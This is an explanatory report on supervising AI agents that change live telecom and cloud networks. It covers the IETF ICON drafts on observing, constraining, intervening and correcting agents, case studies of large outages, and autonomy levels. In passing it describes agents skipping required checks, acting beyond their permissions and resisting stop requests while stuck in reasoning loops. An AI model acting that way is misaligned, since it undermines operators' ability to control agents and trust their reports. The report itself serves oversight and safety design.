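# Human oversight of AI agents in live network operations

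## What these agents do and what supervising them involves

A network operations agent is a software system that uses a large language model to plan and carry out work on a live computer network. Telecom carriers, cloud providers and large companies give these agents tools to set up services, change equipment settings and look for the causes of faults. Supervising an agent means deciding beforehand what it may do, monitoring what it does, and being able to stop it, undo its work and take over. The equipment carries phone calls, card payments and hospital records, so an error can affect customers immediately, and one wrong action on a single device can do harm far beyond it.

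### The network and the people who run it

Most large networks have a network operations centre, a team that keeps the network running, usually in shifts day and night. Its staff look after devices, mainly routers, which pass data between networks, and switches, which connect machines within a building or data centre. A mobile carrier also runs radio base stations. Each device has a configuration, the list of settings that control how it behaves. These include the addresses of its ports, the neighbours it exchanges data with and the traffic it must block. A large router's configuration can run to thousands of lines. To change a configuration, engineers write a configuration diff, which lists the exact lines they will add, remove or change.

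The devices in turn send out telemetry, meaning measurements, logs and reports of their state, such as the number of packets (the small units in which data travels) that a port dropped in the last minute. When a measurement crosses a limit or a link goes dead, monitoring software raises an alarm. Alarms are a poor guide to causes. If a digger cuts one fibre-optic cable, it can set off hundreds of alarms, because every device that relied on the cable reports its own loss. Staff therefore open a ticket, which records the problem, who is working on it and what they have tried. Planned work has tickets too, and staff do the riskier work during a change window, an agreed period, often after midnight, when few customers would notice a mistake and the right engineers are available.

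A newcomer needs to distinguish traffic, routing and management access. Traffic is what customers send, such as calls, web pages and video. Routing determines the path it takes. Routers exchange messages about the destinations they can reach, and each router uses these messages to compute where to forward a packet next. After a change or a fault, routers need some time to recompute their paths, a process engineers call convergence. Management access is the connection an engineer or agent uses to inspect or configure a device. It often runs over the same cables and depends on the same routing as customer traffic, so an engineer or agent who breaks the routing to a distant router may also lose the access needed to repair it. Some operators build a separate management network for this reason.

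### One example of each job

*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists service provisioning, configuration changes and incident diagnosis among the tasks that operators now give to agents.

Provisioning means setting up a service for a customer. Suppose a company orders a private connection between its offices in two cities. The agent reads the order, finds a free port at each end in the inventory, and checks that the path between them has spare capacity. It then writes the settings for the two routers, applies them, sends test packets from one office to the other, and records the result in the ticket. The work tends to go wrong because it spans several devices. If the second router rejects its settings after the first has accepted them, the service is left half configured, and somebody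 has to remove the settings from the first router.

A configuration change can be much smaller and do more damage. Say a carrier wants to repair a link and must first move the traffic off it. Routers prefer the path with the lowest total weight, where the weight of each link is a number that engineers assign. The agent proposes a one-line change that raises the link's weight from 10 to 1,000. If the link carries 60 gigabits per second, and the only other path has room for 100 and already carries 50, that path would now have to carry 110. It would drop packets belonging to customers who had nothing to do with the repair. The diff doesn't include the load on the other path, so the agent has to check it, and the supervisor, the person or team answerable for what the agent does while it runs, has to know whether it did.

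Diagnosis starts from symptoms. For example, customers in one town complain from 14:10 that web pages load halfway and then hang, yet the link to the town is up and has raised no alarm. The agent sends test packets over the link and finds that small ones arrive but large ones are lost. It then finds in the record of recent changes that an engineer lowered the maximum packet size at only one end of the link at 14:02. It reports the mismatch as the likely cause and proposes restoring the old value. The agent has not changed any settings at this point, so a wrong diagnosis wastes little but time unless someone acts on it.

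### The agent's loop and the fixed script

*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern in the diagnosis above as a loop of thought, action and observation. The language model receives the ticket and writes out its reasoning, which ends in a request to use a tool, for instance "send a packet of 1,500 bytes to this address". Ordinary software runs the test and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then reasons again and requests another tool. According to Ma and colleagues, the agent may also break the task into smaller ones, look things up in a store of documents, or ask the supervisor for information. The loop ends when the model writes its final report or when something outside the model stops the loop.

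Network engineers have automated their work for decades, mostly with scripts. An engineer could have written one for this fault that sends a small packet, sends a large packet, and compares the settings at both ends. The script would take the same steps in the same order every time, and it would be useless if the cause were a failing optical part, because nobody had written a branch for that. ITWeb's *What agentic NetOps actually means* similarly distinguishes older automation, which executes playbooks that people wrote in advance, from agents, which choose their own actions and the order in which to take them. The article relays a paper from the training body SANS that a security vendor sponsored.

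This freedom is the reason for using an agent, but it also makes the agent hard to supervise. A colleague can read a whole script before it runs, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may take a different path on a second run of the same ticket. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible statements with no basis in fact, such as the name of a port that the router does not have. The usual protection is a set of fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. Ma and colleagues object that such rules depend on their writers foreseeing every way of failing. Wu and colleagues add that the rules typically examine one input or output at a time, while a series of valid steps can still end in a state that nobody intended.

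Agents still have some things in common with scripts. A faulty script also acts at machine speed, and the agents in some products run scripts themselves. NetBrain, a vendor of network automation software, describes a design in which agents reason about the problem but act through predictable automation that a person has approved. The agent then chooses only the script, the device and the values to fill in. This helps because engineers can test each script beforehand, but the agent could still run a well-tested script on the wrong router.

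### Observing, constraining, intervening and correcting

Wu et al. and Ma et al. wrote their two documents as a pair, and both appeared in July 2026 as Internet-Drafts. These are working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The project is called ICON, for intervention, control and observability. One draft describes the problem, and the other sets out the requirements and names four aims: observation, constraint, intervention and correction. The link repair shows what each aim would involve.

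Observing means being able to see what the agent is doing and why, from the records its software sends out. The supervisor should see the proposed cost of 1,000 and the load figures the agent relied on, or see that it read none. Constraining, which the drafts call "control", happens before the agent starts. Wu and colleagues define it as setting a deterministic boundary, which holds whatever the model writes. For example, the boundary might let this agent change costs on these two routers between 02:00 and 04:00 and do nothing else. Intervention is their term for an emergency action against an agent that has crossed a boundary or is causing harm. If the second path begins to drop packets, the supervisor pauses the agent or ends its run. Correction keeps the agent running but fixes its information or its plan, for instance by supplying the missing load figure or editing the change before the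 agent applies it.

The terms are not quite settled. The abstract of the problem statement lists the ability to observe, constrain, correct and terminate, "at any point, for any reason", whatever the agent's degree of autonomy. Ma and colleagues replace "terminate" with the broader "intervene", which includes a pause, and their detailed requirements list correction as part of intervention. The difference matters because killing an agent in the middle of a job on two routers may leave one of them changed and the other not, so a supervisor who can only terminate an agent will sometimes make things worse by doing so.

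Wu and colleagues define human oversight as keeping humans actively involved in continuous monitoring. They also argue that agents act faster than people can oversee them, that operators lack the tools to close this gap, and that sending every decision to a person is usually impractical. If they are right, nobody can supervise a busy agent just by watching it. ICON's solution is to put software between the agent and the people overseeing it.

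Ma and colleagues therefore arrange the system in three layers above the network itself. The top layer is human oversight, where people set policies, decide cases that agents refer to them, give emergency orders and comment afterwards on how the agent performed. The middle layer, the agent management plane, is the supervision system. It collects records of what agents do, turns the supervisors' policies into rules that machines can apply, and issues orders such as pause or terminate. The bottom layer, the agent execution plane, is where agents run, call their tools and interact with the network. It also applies the rules before an agent takes up a task, before it acts, and before it delivers its answer.

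The separation between the middle and bottom layers is the main safeguard in the design. An agent stuck in an endless chain of reasoning cannot respond to a request to stop, so the stop order has to take effect without the model processing it. The supervision system might be less independent in a real installation. Ma and colleagues expect people to give orders in everyday language, which the management plane translates into structured signals, and they allow the management plane to be part of "an upper-layer supervisor Agent". In that case, a second language model might interpret the order to stop the first. An operator can avoid this by giving the stop command a fixed form and a separate path.

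The architecture is also at an early stage. The first version of the requirements draft by Ma and colleagues, dated 6 July, placed a separate enforcement component between the supervisors' software and the agents. It defined a supervisor as a human operator, an automated system or an orchestrator (software that directs other agents). The second version, dated 19 July, dropped both the component and the definition.

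Neither draft is a standard. The IETF's document tracker lists both the problem statement and the requirements as individual drafts, which means they have the backing of their authors but not of a working group. The authors work for the network equipment vendors Huawei and Cisco and the carrier Telefónica, and the problem statement also has an author from China Mobile. The vendors have products to sell in this field, but they also know the equipment well. The drafts prescribe no protocol, so no product can yet claim to comply with ICON, and they report no trial of the architecture. For now, they are useful as a vocabulary and a checklist.

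The two drafts have made modest progress through the IETF. Their file names refer to the operations and management working group, but neither was on the agenda for the group's July session (IETF, 2026). A related draft on agents and digital twins (models of a network on which engineers can try out a change) got ten minutes on a research group's IETF agenda that week. The two drafts expire in January 2027 unless their authors renew them, and the next IETF meeting, scheduled for 14 to 20 November 2026, is the last regular one before then.

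### How far operators have deployed such agents

Ma and colleagues write that operators increasingly deploy agents for network management, but they give no figures. Carriers are working on the subject. In March 2026, organisers signing as Zhenqiang, Daniel and Qin announced an IETF side meeting on agents for running IP networks, with speakers from Deutsche Telekom, Swisscom and China Mobile. The Deutsche Telekom talk was titled "Unexpected Incidents with Multi-Agent Collaboration", and the China Mobile talk was about using an agent and a digital twin for network changes. The programme shows interest and some experience, but not that any of these companies lets an agent change routers in its live network.

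Ray Massad, an infrastructure engineer at the American health system Geisinger, says NetBrain's software cut the time needed to find a root cause from between six and eight hours to minutes. He also values being shown which causes have been ruled out. His only comment on the software's extension to change management is that he looks forward to it. NetBrain chose this testimony for a press release of September 2026, but it still shows that the software was in use for diagnosis before it was used for changes. In the same release, NetBrain reports 85 per cent less effort in carrying out and validating changes, but that figure is for engineers using its platform, not agents working in their place.

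Verdict's *From static pipes to agentic networks* reports the largest claim, Huawei's, of more than 20 use cases in operation across 120 carriers' networks. A "use case" may be anything from summarising alarms to rerouting traffic, and the article does not break the number down by what the agents may change, so the figure is weak evidence of how much authority carriers have handed over.

Product schedules point to an earlier stage, at least for carriers. Verdict's *Cisco announces rollout of new AgenticOps features for IT operations* reported that in February 2026 Cisco's agent functions for service providers were still in beta, while its tools for campus and branch networks were beginning to ship. *Tekoäly saa Nokian IP-verkoissa rajat ja säännöt*, in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reported that Nokia chose troubleshooting as the first use of its agent framework for carriers' IP networks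 and planned the commercial release for the end of 2026. Vendors have good reason to start with troubleshooting, since an agent that only investigates doesn't need permission to change anything.

When agents do propose changes, a person still commonly approves them. Nick Edwards, a vice president at Cisco, says in R&D World's *Cisco's bet on agentic ops* that he wants to be the one with "the finger on the button". Customers can choose to give agents more authority, and NetBrain already offers a mode in which they act autonomously. Interest in such modes seems to be growing. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports that 1,000 IT professionals surveyed by Cisco were willing to let agents act on their own as networks grow more complex and alerts multiply. Cisco sells such agents, and the 80% figure in the headline measures what people would accept,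 which may be quite different from what they have switched on.

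## How one change becomes a large outage

Devices on a network react to each other, so a wrong setting on one router can cut off customers hundreds of miles away. Engineers call it a cascading failure when one fault overloads other parts of the network, or gives them wrong information, until they fail too. Cascading failures happened long before AI agents, and large outages usually involve several of the mechanisms that cause them.

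### Load that moves to a neighbour

Suppose three paths, A, B and C, connect the same two cities. Each can carry up to 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and they currently carry 70, 60 and 50 Gb/s. An agent investigating complaints finds errors on A. As in the link repair described earlier, it raises the routing cost on the interface where A leaves the router. B now has the lowest cost, so all of A's traffic moves to B.

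| Stage | Gb/s offered to A | Gb/s offered to B | Gb/s offered to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| After the agent raises A's cost | 0 | 130 | 50 |
| After B fails | 0 | 0 | 180 |

B must now drop at least 30 Gb/s, but it may stay in service. Routers exchange short "hello" messages over each link, and a router that misses several in a row treats the link as dead. Operators normally give these messages priority over customer traffic. Without that priority, the overload on B crowds the messages out, the routers stop using B, and C receives 180 Gb/s. If C then fails in the same way, the routers fall back on A, which is less preferred but still available, and A can't carry 180 Gb/s either. Meanwhile B is empty, so its hello messages get through again and the traffic returns to it. The load can keep moving between the paths until someone reduces it.

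The agent's change was valid and touched one interface. The router accepted it, and if the agent checks its work by looking at A, it will see that the errors have stopped, because A no longer carries traffic. The network had enough capacity, since B and C together can hold 200 Gb/s and the total load is 180. If half of A's traffic had gone to each, B would have carried 95 and C 85. To foresee the failure, the agent or its supervisor needed to know the load on B and which path the routers would choose next. The blast radius, meaning everything a change could harm, was all three paths and every customer on them.

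### Retries, copied mistakes, conflicts and lost access

Phones and programs usually repeat a request that gets no answer. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If it stalls and every client makes three more attempts, the load can reach 3,200 a second, and the server may stay overloaded even after someone fixes the original fault. Attempts multiply along a chain of programs, so if three programs in a row each make up to four attempts, one tap on a phone can send 64 requests to the database at the end of the chain.

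Mistakes also spread by copying. Operators keep their devices uniform because that makes faults easier to find. They use central tools to send a change to thousands of devices at once, so a faulty line can reach all of them. A spare router is then no help, because it has the same faulty line as the router it should replace. Routing protocols copy information too, as each router passes what it has learned to its neighbours. A staged rollout, in which a change reaches a small part of the network first, limits the damage.

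Two automated systems can also undo each other's work. For example, one program might raise the routing metric of any link with errors so that traffic avoids it, while another compares every router with its approved configuration every ten minutes and restores whatever differs. Traffic would repeatedly leave the link and return, the routers would recompute their paths each time, and both programs would log only successes. Programs can also conflict when one acts on information that the other has just made out of date.

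Finally, a fault can cut off the management access engineers need for repairs. This lengthens an outage even when it doesn't widen it, because engineers have to travel to equipment they normally reach remotely. If an agent runs on the far side of the break, a supervisor may also be unable to reach the agent.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook (2021) traced its outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess available capacity took down all the backbone's connections. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug.

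The fault then spread through a safety feature. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers advertise routes to themselves through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which separate networks use to exchange routes. If a DNS server loses contact with the data centres, it treats its own site's connection as faulty and withdraws its routes. This works well when one site is cut off and others can take over. But the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew its routes, and nobody outside could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

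This took minutes. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* puts the start at 15:42 UTC and the loss of all routes to an important DNS server at 15:53:47. Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service, noticed at 15:58 that the routes had gone, according to its *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. The failure also put load on other people's systems. Bill Woodcock of the Packet Clearing House told Krebs on Security (2021) that his organisation saw 40 per cent more wayward DNS traffic worldwide during the outage, probably because apps kept requesting addresses that no server could supply.

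Repair took hours, and the first signs of recovery came at about 21:00 UTC, according to ThousandEyes. The engineers had lost their normal access to the data centres and also their out-of-band access, the separate connection meant for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on DNS and failed with it. Facebook sent people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was back, engineers still had to restore services gradually, because a sudden surge could have caused new crashes and strained the electrical systems. Facebook credits the smooth restart to its "storm" drills, in which staff deliberately take a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never run a drill for the loss of the entire backbone.

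Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the audit tool, but the company declined to add to its published account. Outsiders therefore don't know what the command was or what was wrong with the tool, and can't judge how easily a better check would have caught the mistake.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

The Canadian carrier Rogers lost mobile, home internet, business and emergency-call services nationwide for about a day, leaving more than 12 million customers without service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, gives the fullest account, although the published version omits many technical details.

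Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 in the morning, staff cleaning up the configuration of a distribution router deleted a filter. Distribution routers connect customers' access networks to the core, and this filter limited the routes that they passed to the core routers. Without it, the distribution routers passed on the full routing tables they had learned through BGP. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept. They started failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had exceeded their memory and they could no longer process traffic.

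Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. But its risk-assessment algorithm gave weight to earlier successes, and after five phases without trouble it rated the deletion as low risk. The deletion therefore did not need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory testing. Xona Partners regard the low rating as contrary to industry practice, because changing how routes pass from BGP into a core network is dangerous even when the previous steps have gone well.

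The management network ran over the core that had failed, so remote staff couldn't reach the routers or read their error logs. Many of them also used Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home, which made it hard to call a team together. Staff took more than two hours to reach the network operations centre, and it was close to five before Rogers sent out SIM cards from other carriers so that people at remote sites could talk to each other. Rogers had also made several changes during the same window, which left engineers with two change tickets to suspect. They first focused on the core routers that had crashed instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

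The radio masts stayed on while the core was down, so many phones did not switch to another carrier for emergency calls. Rogers told the emergency-call providers about the outage almost four hours after it began. During the restoration, its engineers limited the rate at which phones could register, so that millions of devices reconnecting at once would not bring the network down again. They had learned to do this from a Rogers outage in April 2021.

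### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

The outage in us-east-1, the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud business, began when two copies of one program interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database service that programs find by looking up its name in DNS. The list of machines behind that name changes constantly, so AWS automates the updates. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that specify which machines should receive traffic and in what proportion. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply those plans independently, so that the failure of one copy doesn't stop the updates.

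Shortly before midnight, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own old one at DynamoDB's main regional address. At the same time, the second Enactor began its clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. It deleted the plan the slow Enactor had just applied, which removed every address for the service. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

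| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's regional address becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes bring back important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers throttle requests for new virtual servers and start restarting the system that manages them |
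| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start again, but a backlog delays their network settings |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | Launches of virtual servers return to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The DNS fault lasted less than three hours, but the disruption went on for more than 14. Much of the delay came from retries. The system that manages AWS's virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts them, and it relies on DynamoDB to renew the lease every few minutes. The leases ran out during the DNS fault. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet, but each attempt took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its engineers had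 no established procedure for recovering from it. They eventually cut the incoming work and restarted machines to empty the queues.

Automated systems then came into conflict. Load balancers distribute requests among servers, and a health-check system removes any that don't respond. The health-check system was now checking new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check, passed the next, and went in and out of service. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. Service improved once engineers turned the failover off.

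The outage also made it harder for some customers to respond. Until 1:25 a.m., some had trouble signing in to the console they use to manage their systems, and they couldn't open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem there returned invalid account data and locked out legitimate users.

### Automated checks that let the change through

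None of these outages involved an AI agent. Rogers staff deleted the filter themselves, a maintenance command brought down Facebook's backbone, and the AWS programs followed fixed rules that engineers had written. But each company had an automated check in place. Facebook had an audit tool, Rogers had a risk algorithm, and the AWS Enactor compared the ages of two plans before starting work. People who supervise agents will rely on the same types of checks: command filters, risk scores and tests of conditions before an action. The AWS failure suggests that such a test should run again immediately before the action, since conditions may have changed since the first test.

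The Rogers algorithm used the success of five phases as evidence about a sixth phase that did something different. An operator who gives an agent more authority after fifty changes without a problem is making a similar inference, even though the fifty-first change may be of a different kind.

Automatic protection also worsened two of the outages. Facebook's DNS servers and Amazon's load-balancer failover both responded as designed for a local fault, but in each case the fault was widespread. An agent might do better than a fixed rule, because it could notice that every site had reported the same problem in the same minute and ask a person before acting. These cases provide no evidence that agents would do so reliably.

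Three famous outages can't show that automation makes networks less reliable overall. DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, far too many for people to keep current by hand, and the outages that automation prevents leave no public report. As Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb says of outages generally in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), "No one notices when things go right." AWS did not give up on automation, but it disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could repair them and decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer may remove during a failover. Such a limit applies whatever the software's reason for acting, so it would also be useful against an agent's mistakes.

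### Several agents on one network

An operator may run one agent for repairs, another for upgrades and a third for saving power, possibly from different vendors. Wu and colleagues warn of failures in which each agent's actions look correct and follow its own plan, but the combined actions produce "a catastrophic network state".

Suppose the three paths have lighter loads, with A and B carrying 40 Gb/s each and C carrying 30. A repair agent wants to empty A and calculates that B would then carry 80, which fits. An upgrade agent wants to empty C and calculates that B would carry 70, which also fits. If both agents check the loads before either moves traffic, B receives 110, more than it can carry. A supervisor who reviewed each plan separately would approve both, and both would pass a rule applied to one change at a time. The operator could let only one agent at a time change this group of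 paths, which would slow the work somewhat, or have software reserve the capacity on B for whichever agent requests it first.

One agent's failure can also spread to others, a narrower case that Wu and colleagues call "cascading failure". For example, a diagnosis agent might name a port that doesn't exist, and a repair agent might accept the name and pick the nearest match. According to the draft, an outcome can depend on a long chain of agents and models, so operators may struggle to trace responsibility to one agent, one model's decision or the person who was supposed to be in control.

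These are predictions. Wu and colleagues cite no outage in which several network agents combined to cause harm, and the incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was about a single agent's permissions. The closest documented case is the collision of the two Enactors at AWS, which shows that independent programs with a shared task can interfere with each other even when the same engineers wrote both. AWS could reconstruct the sequence of events and fix the code. Agents that choose their own steps would probably be harder to analyse, because the same two agents might not collide the same way again.

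### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several banks and an internal National Security Agency network all suffered outages. Some people immediately blamed AI agents. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. No explanation published so far shows that an agent caused any of the outages, but officials have linked some of them to AI less directly.

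Microsoft's outage spread as failing servers shifted their load onto others, according to the company's preliminary report, relayed in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The software on Microsoft's network gateway servers had contained a defect since July. On 12 November a routine failover of Teams, the company's meeting and chat service, sent extra traffic through these servers while about 14 per cent of them were out of service for an unrelated reason. Even without the failover, the missing servers would have left each of the others with roughly 16 per cent more work. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the rest, until more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft said that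 neither AI agents nor a cyberattack played any part.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States the next day from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) summarises what the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December. A first attempt had failed in October. During the second, the technician didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect and continued despite configuration problems. This sent a flood of traffic over the backup copper line. Older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the disruption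 reached 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Bedford had said in November that investigators had found no evidence of an AI-related cause.

AI models have recently found many software flaws, and companies are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use the same models to exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches of this sort had played a part in the NSA and banking outages. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a broader explanation. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports him as saying that the authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the outages happened because companies were patching "on much larger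 scale" than before.

Patching strains staff. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had 3,000 employees and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, added that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. A supervisor reviewing the one-line change to path A wouldn't see its effects on other systems either.

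Still, the evidence for the patching explanation is mostly second-hand, and it doesn't fit every case. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks, and the NSA issued only a brief statement. The FAA described an equipment upgrade, and IBTimes UK's summary of the Microsoft report mentions no security patch. Fong-Jones told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were cascading failures of a type known for decades. Downdetector, a service that counts users' reports of faults, recorded nearly 6 million in the United States, its highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days there had been three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

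Even where a hurried patch caused an outage, nobody has established how much AI contributed. Forlini asks whether the tools overstated the urgency of the flaws, and whether they recommended changes in bulk that someone approved without proper vetting. The companies have not answered publicly.

The air traffic case is also still disputed. L3Harris attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new routers, had said in the days after the outage that they "did not fail". L3Harris also says it asked the manufacturer for a software change, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said on 1 December that it had received no such request, as Travel Noire reports. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that L3Harris has not explained why 68 devices of the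 same model were already running without trouble. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy requested an independent investigation of the contractor on 2 December. There may be no such inquiry into the other outages. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025, and *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the affected institutions have largely had to investigate themselves.

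## Deciding which tasks an agent may do alone

Before connecting an agent to live equipment, an operator has to decide which tasks it may do without asking. The telecom industry has a common scale of autonomy levels, based on how much work and authority people have handed to the software. The scale is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do, so operators also need a finer way to sort tasks.

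### The industry's levels, L0 to L5

TM Forum, a trade association for telecom companies, set out a shared classification in its *Autonomous Networks whitepaper* (2019). 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has a similar one, published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). The 3GPP classification divides network operations into five kinds of task. Awareness means collecting data, analysis means working out what is wrong and what might help, decision means choosing an action, and execution means carrying it out. Intent handling means turning a goal such as "no dropped calls in this district" into detailed instructions and checking whether the network meets that goal.

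| Level | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing by itself | All five kinds of task |
| L1, assisted | Part of execution and awareness | The rest of both, and all analysis, decisions and intent handling |
| L2, preliminary | All execution, part of awareness and analysis | Share the monitoring and analysis, make every decision, handle intent |
| L3, intermediate | All execution and awareness, part of analysis and decision | Share the analysis and decisions, write the rules for the software's part, handle intent |
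| L4, advanced | All execution, awareness, analysis and decision | Set the goals and share the work of translating them |
| L5, full | Everything, in every scenario | Nothing routine, though they can still overrule the software |

In the link repair described earlier, a person would choose the new routing cost, and a Level 2 system would help analyse the loads and apply it. A Level 3 system could choose the cost under rules that a person had written. At Level 4, the person might only ask for the link to be free of traffic by two in the morning. At every level, a decision that a person has reviewed takes priority over the software's own.

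The autonomy level a company announces usually describes one job, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out, although companies often present it as describing their whole network. For example, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for a system built with Ericsson. The system deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. It predicts the problem, finds the cause, and applies a fix that it can roll back automatically. No human is involved in "the standard operational flow", but somebody still has to handle whatever falls outside it.

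TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators by June, but it places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. The same article cites the firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators and found that none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

The levels also don't rank tasks by danger. According to 3GPP's *7.3.3 Generic autonomy capability description for management system*, a Level 1 system can reset hardware and return a device to its backup software if people have specified when. A Level 4 system might do nothing more drastic than adjust antennas. An operator who approves "Level 3 for fault management" still hasn't decided which commands the agent may issue, or to which routers.

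### A contract for each level

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a scheme that settles those details. They describe four levels for agents built on language models. A copilot searches and summarises. An analyst runs its own queries to diagnose faults. A planner-executor drafts changes and applies some of them through approved tools, and a closed-loop controller continuously detects and repairs faults within narrow limits. Each level is a contract between the agent and the systems around it:

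C = (T, R, G, U, B)

The table explains the letters using an invented contract for resetting a routing session, the connection over which two neighbouring routers exchange routes. In a reset, the routers drop the connection and rebuild it, which often fixes a stuck session.

| Part | What it specifies | Example for one session reset |
|---|---|---|
| T, tools | What the agent may use to read, to propose and to execute | Read the session's state and logs; reset one named session |
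| R, required evidence | What the agent must find out before it concludes or acts | The session has been stuck for five minutes, the neighbour answers test packets, and another path is carrying the traffic |
| G, gates | Checks that the agent cannot bypass | Separate software confirms that the session is on the approved list and the evidence is under a minute old |
| U, rollout and undo duties | How the agent applies, reverses and records a change | Save the state first, compare the number of routes afterwards, call an engineer if it has fallen, and log every step |
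| B, budgets | Limits on tool calls, computing, time and risk | 20 tool calls, ten minutes, and one reset of this session a day |

The most important distinction within T in practice is between tools for proposing and tools for executing. An agent with only proposing tools can write a configuration diff, but it can't apply one until the operator adds a tool for executing. Bilal and colleagues treat that addition as the point where the agent stops being an adviser and the gates and undo duties become essential.

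An agent complies with the contract during a run only if it collects the required evidence, stays within its budgets, passes the gates before every action and completes its rollout and undo duties. Software can check this from the record. An agent that resets the right session without checking the other path has broken the contract, even if no customer notices. The software check lets the operator learn about the shortcut before it causes an outage.

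The risk budget is harder to use than the others. It caps the probability that a change will violate the operator's policy or a property the network must keep, such as the absence of routing loops. Somebody has to estimate that probability from independently checked test results. Bilal and colleagues stress that the language model can't supply the limit. They offer the whole contract as a template and don't claim that anyone has tested all its parts together.

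### Better evidence for reading than for changing

The same survey examined whether safeguards have kept pace with the authority agents receive. It draws on 185 sources, 28 of which directly evaluate language models on network or IT operations. Only 13 of those 28 describe operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors with limited power to make changes.

Six of the eight copilots and analysts were connected to production systems or evaluated on production incidents. Of the five planner-executors, one had evidence from an operational case, and the other four ran in testbeds, sandboxes or similar controlled settings. None of the 13 systems went through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, and none demonstrated a rollback mechanism that outsiders had assessed. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the evidence is fairly strong for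 reading and diagnosis but much less complete for changing and acting.

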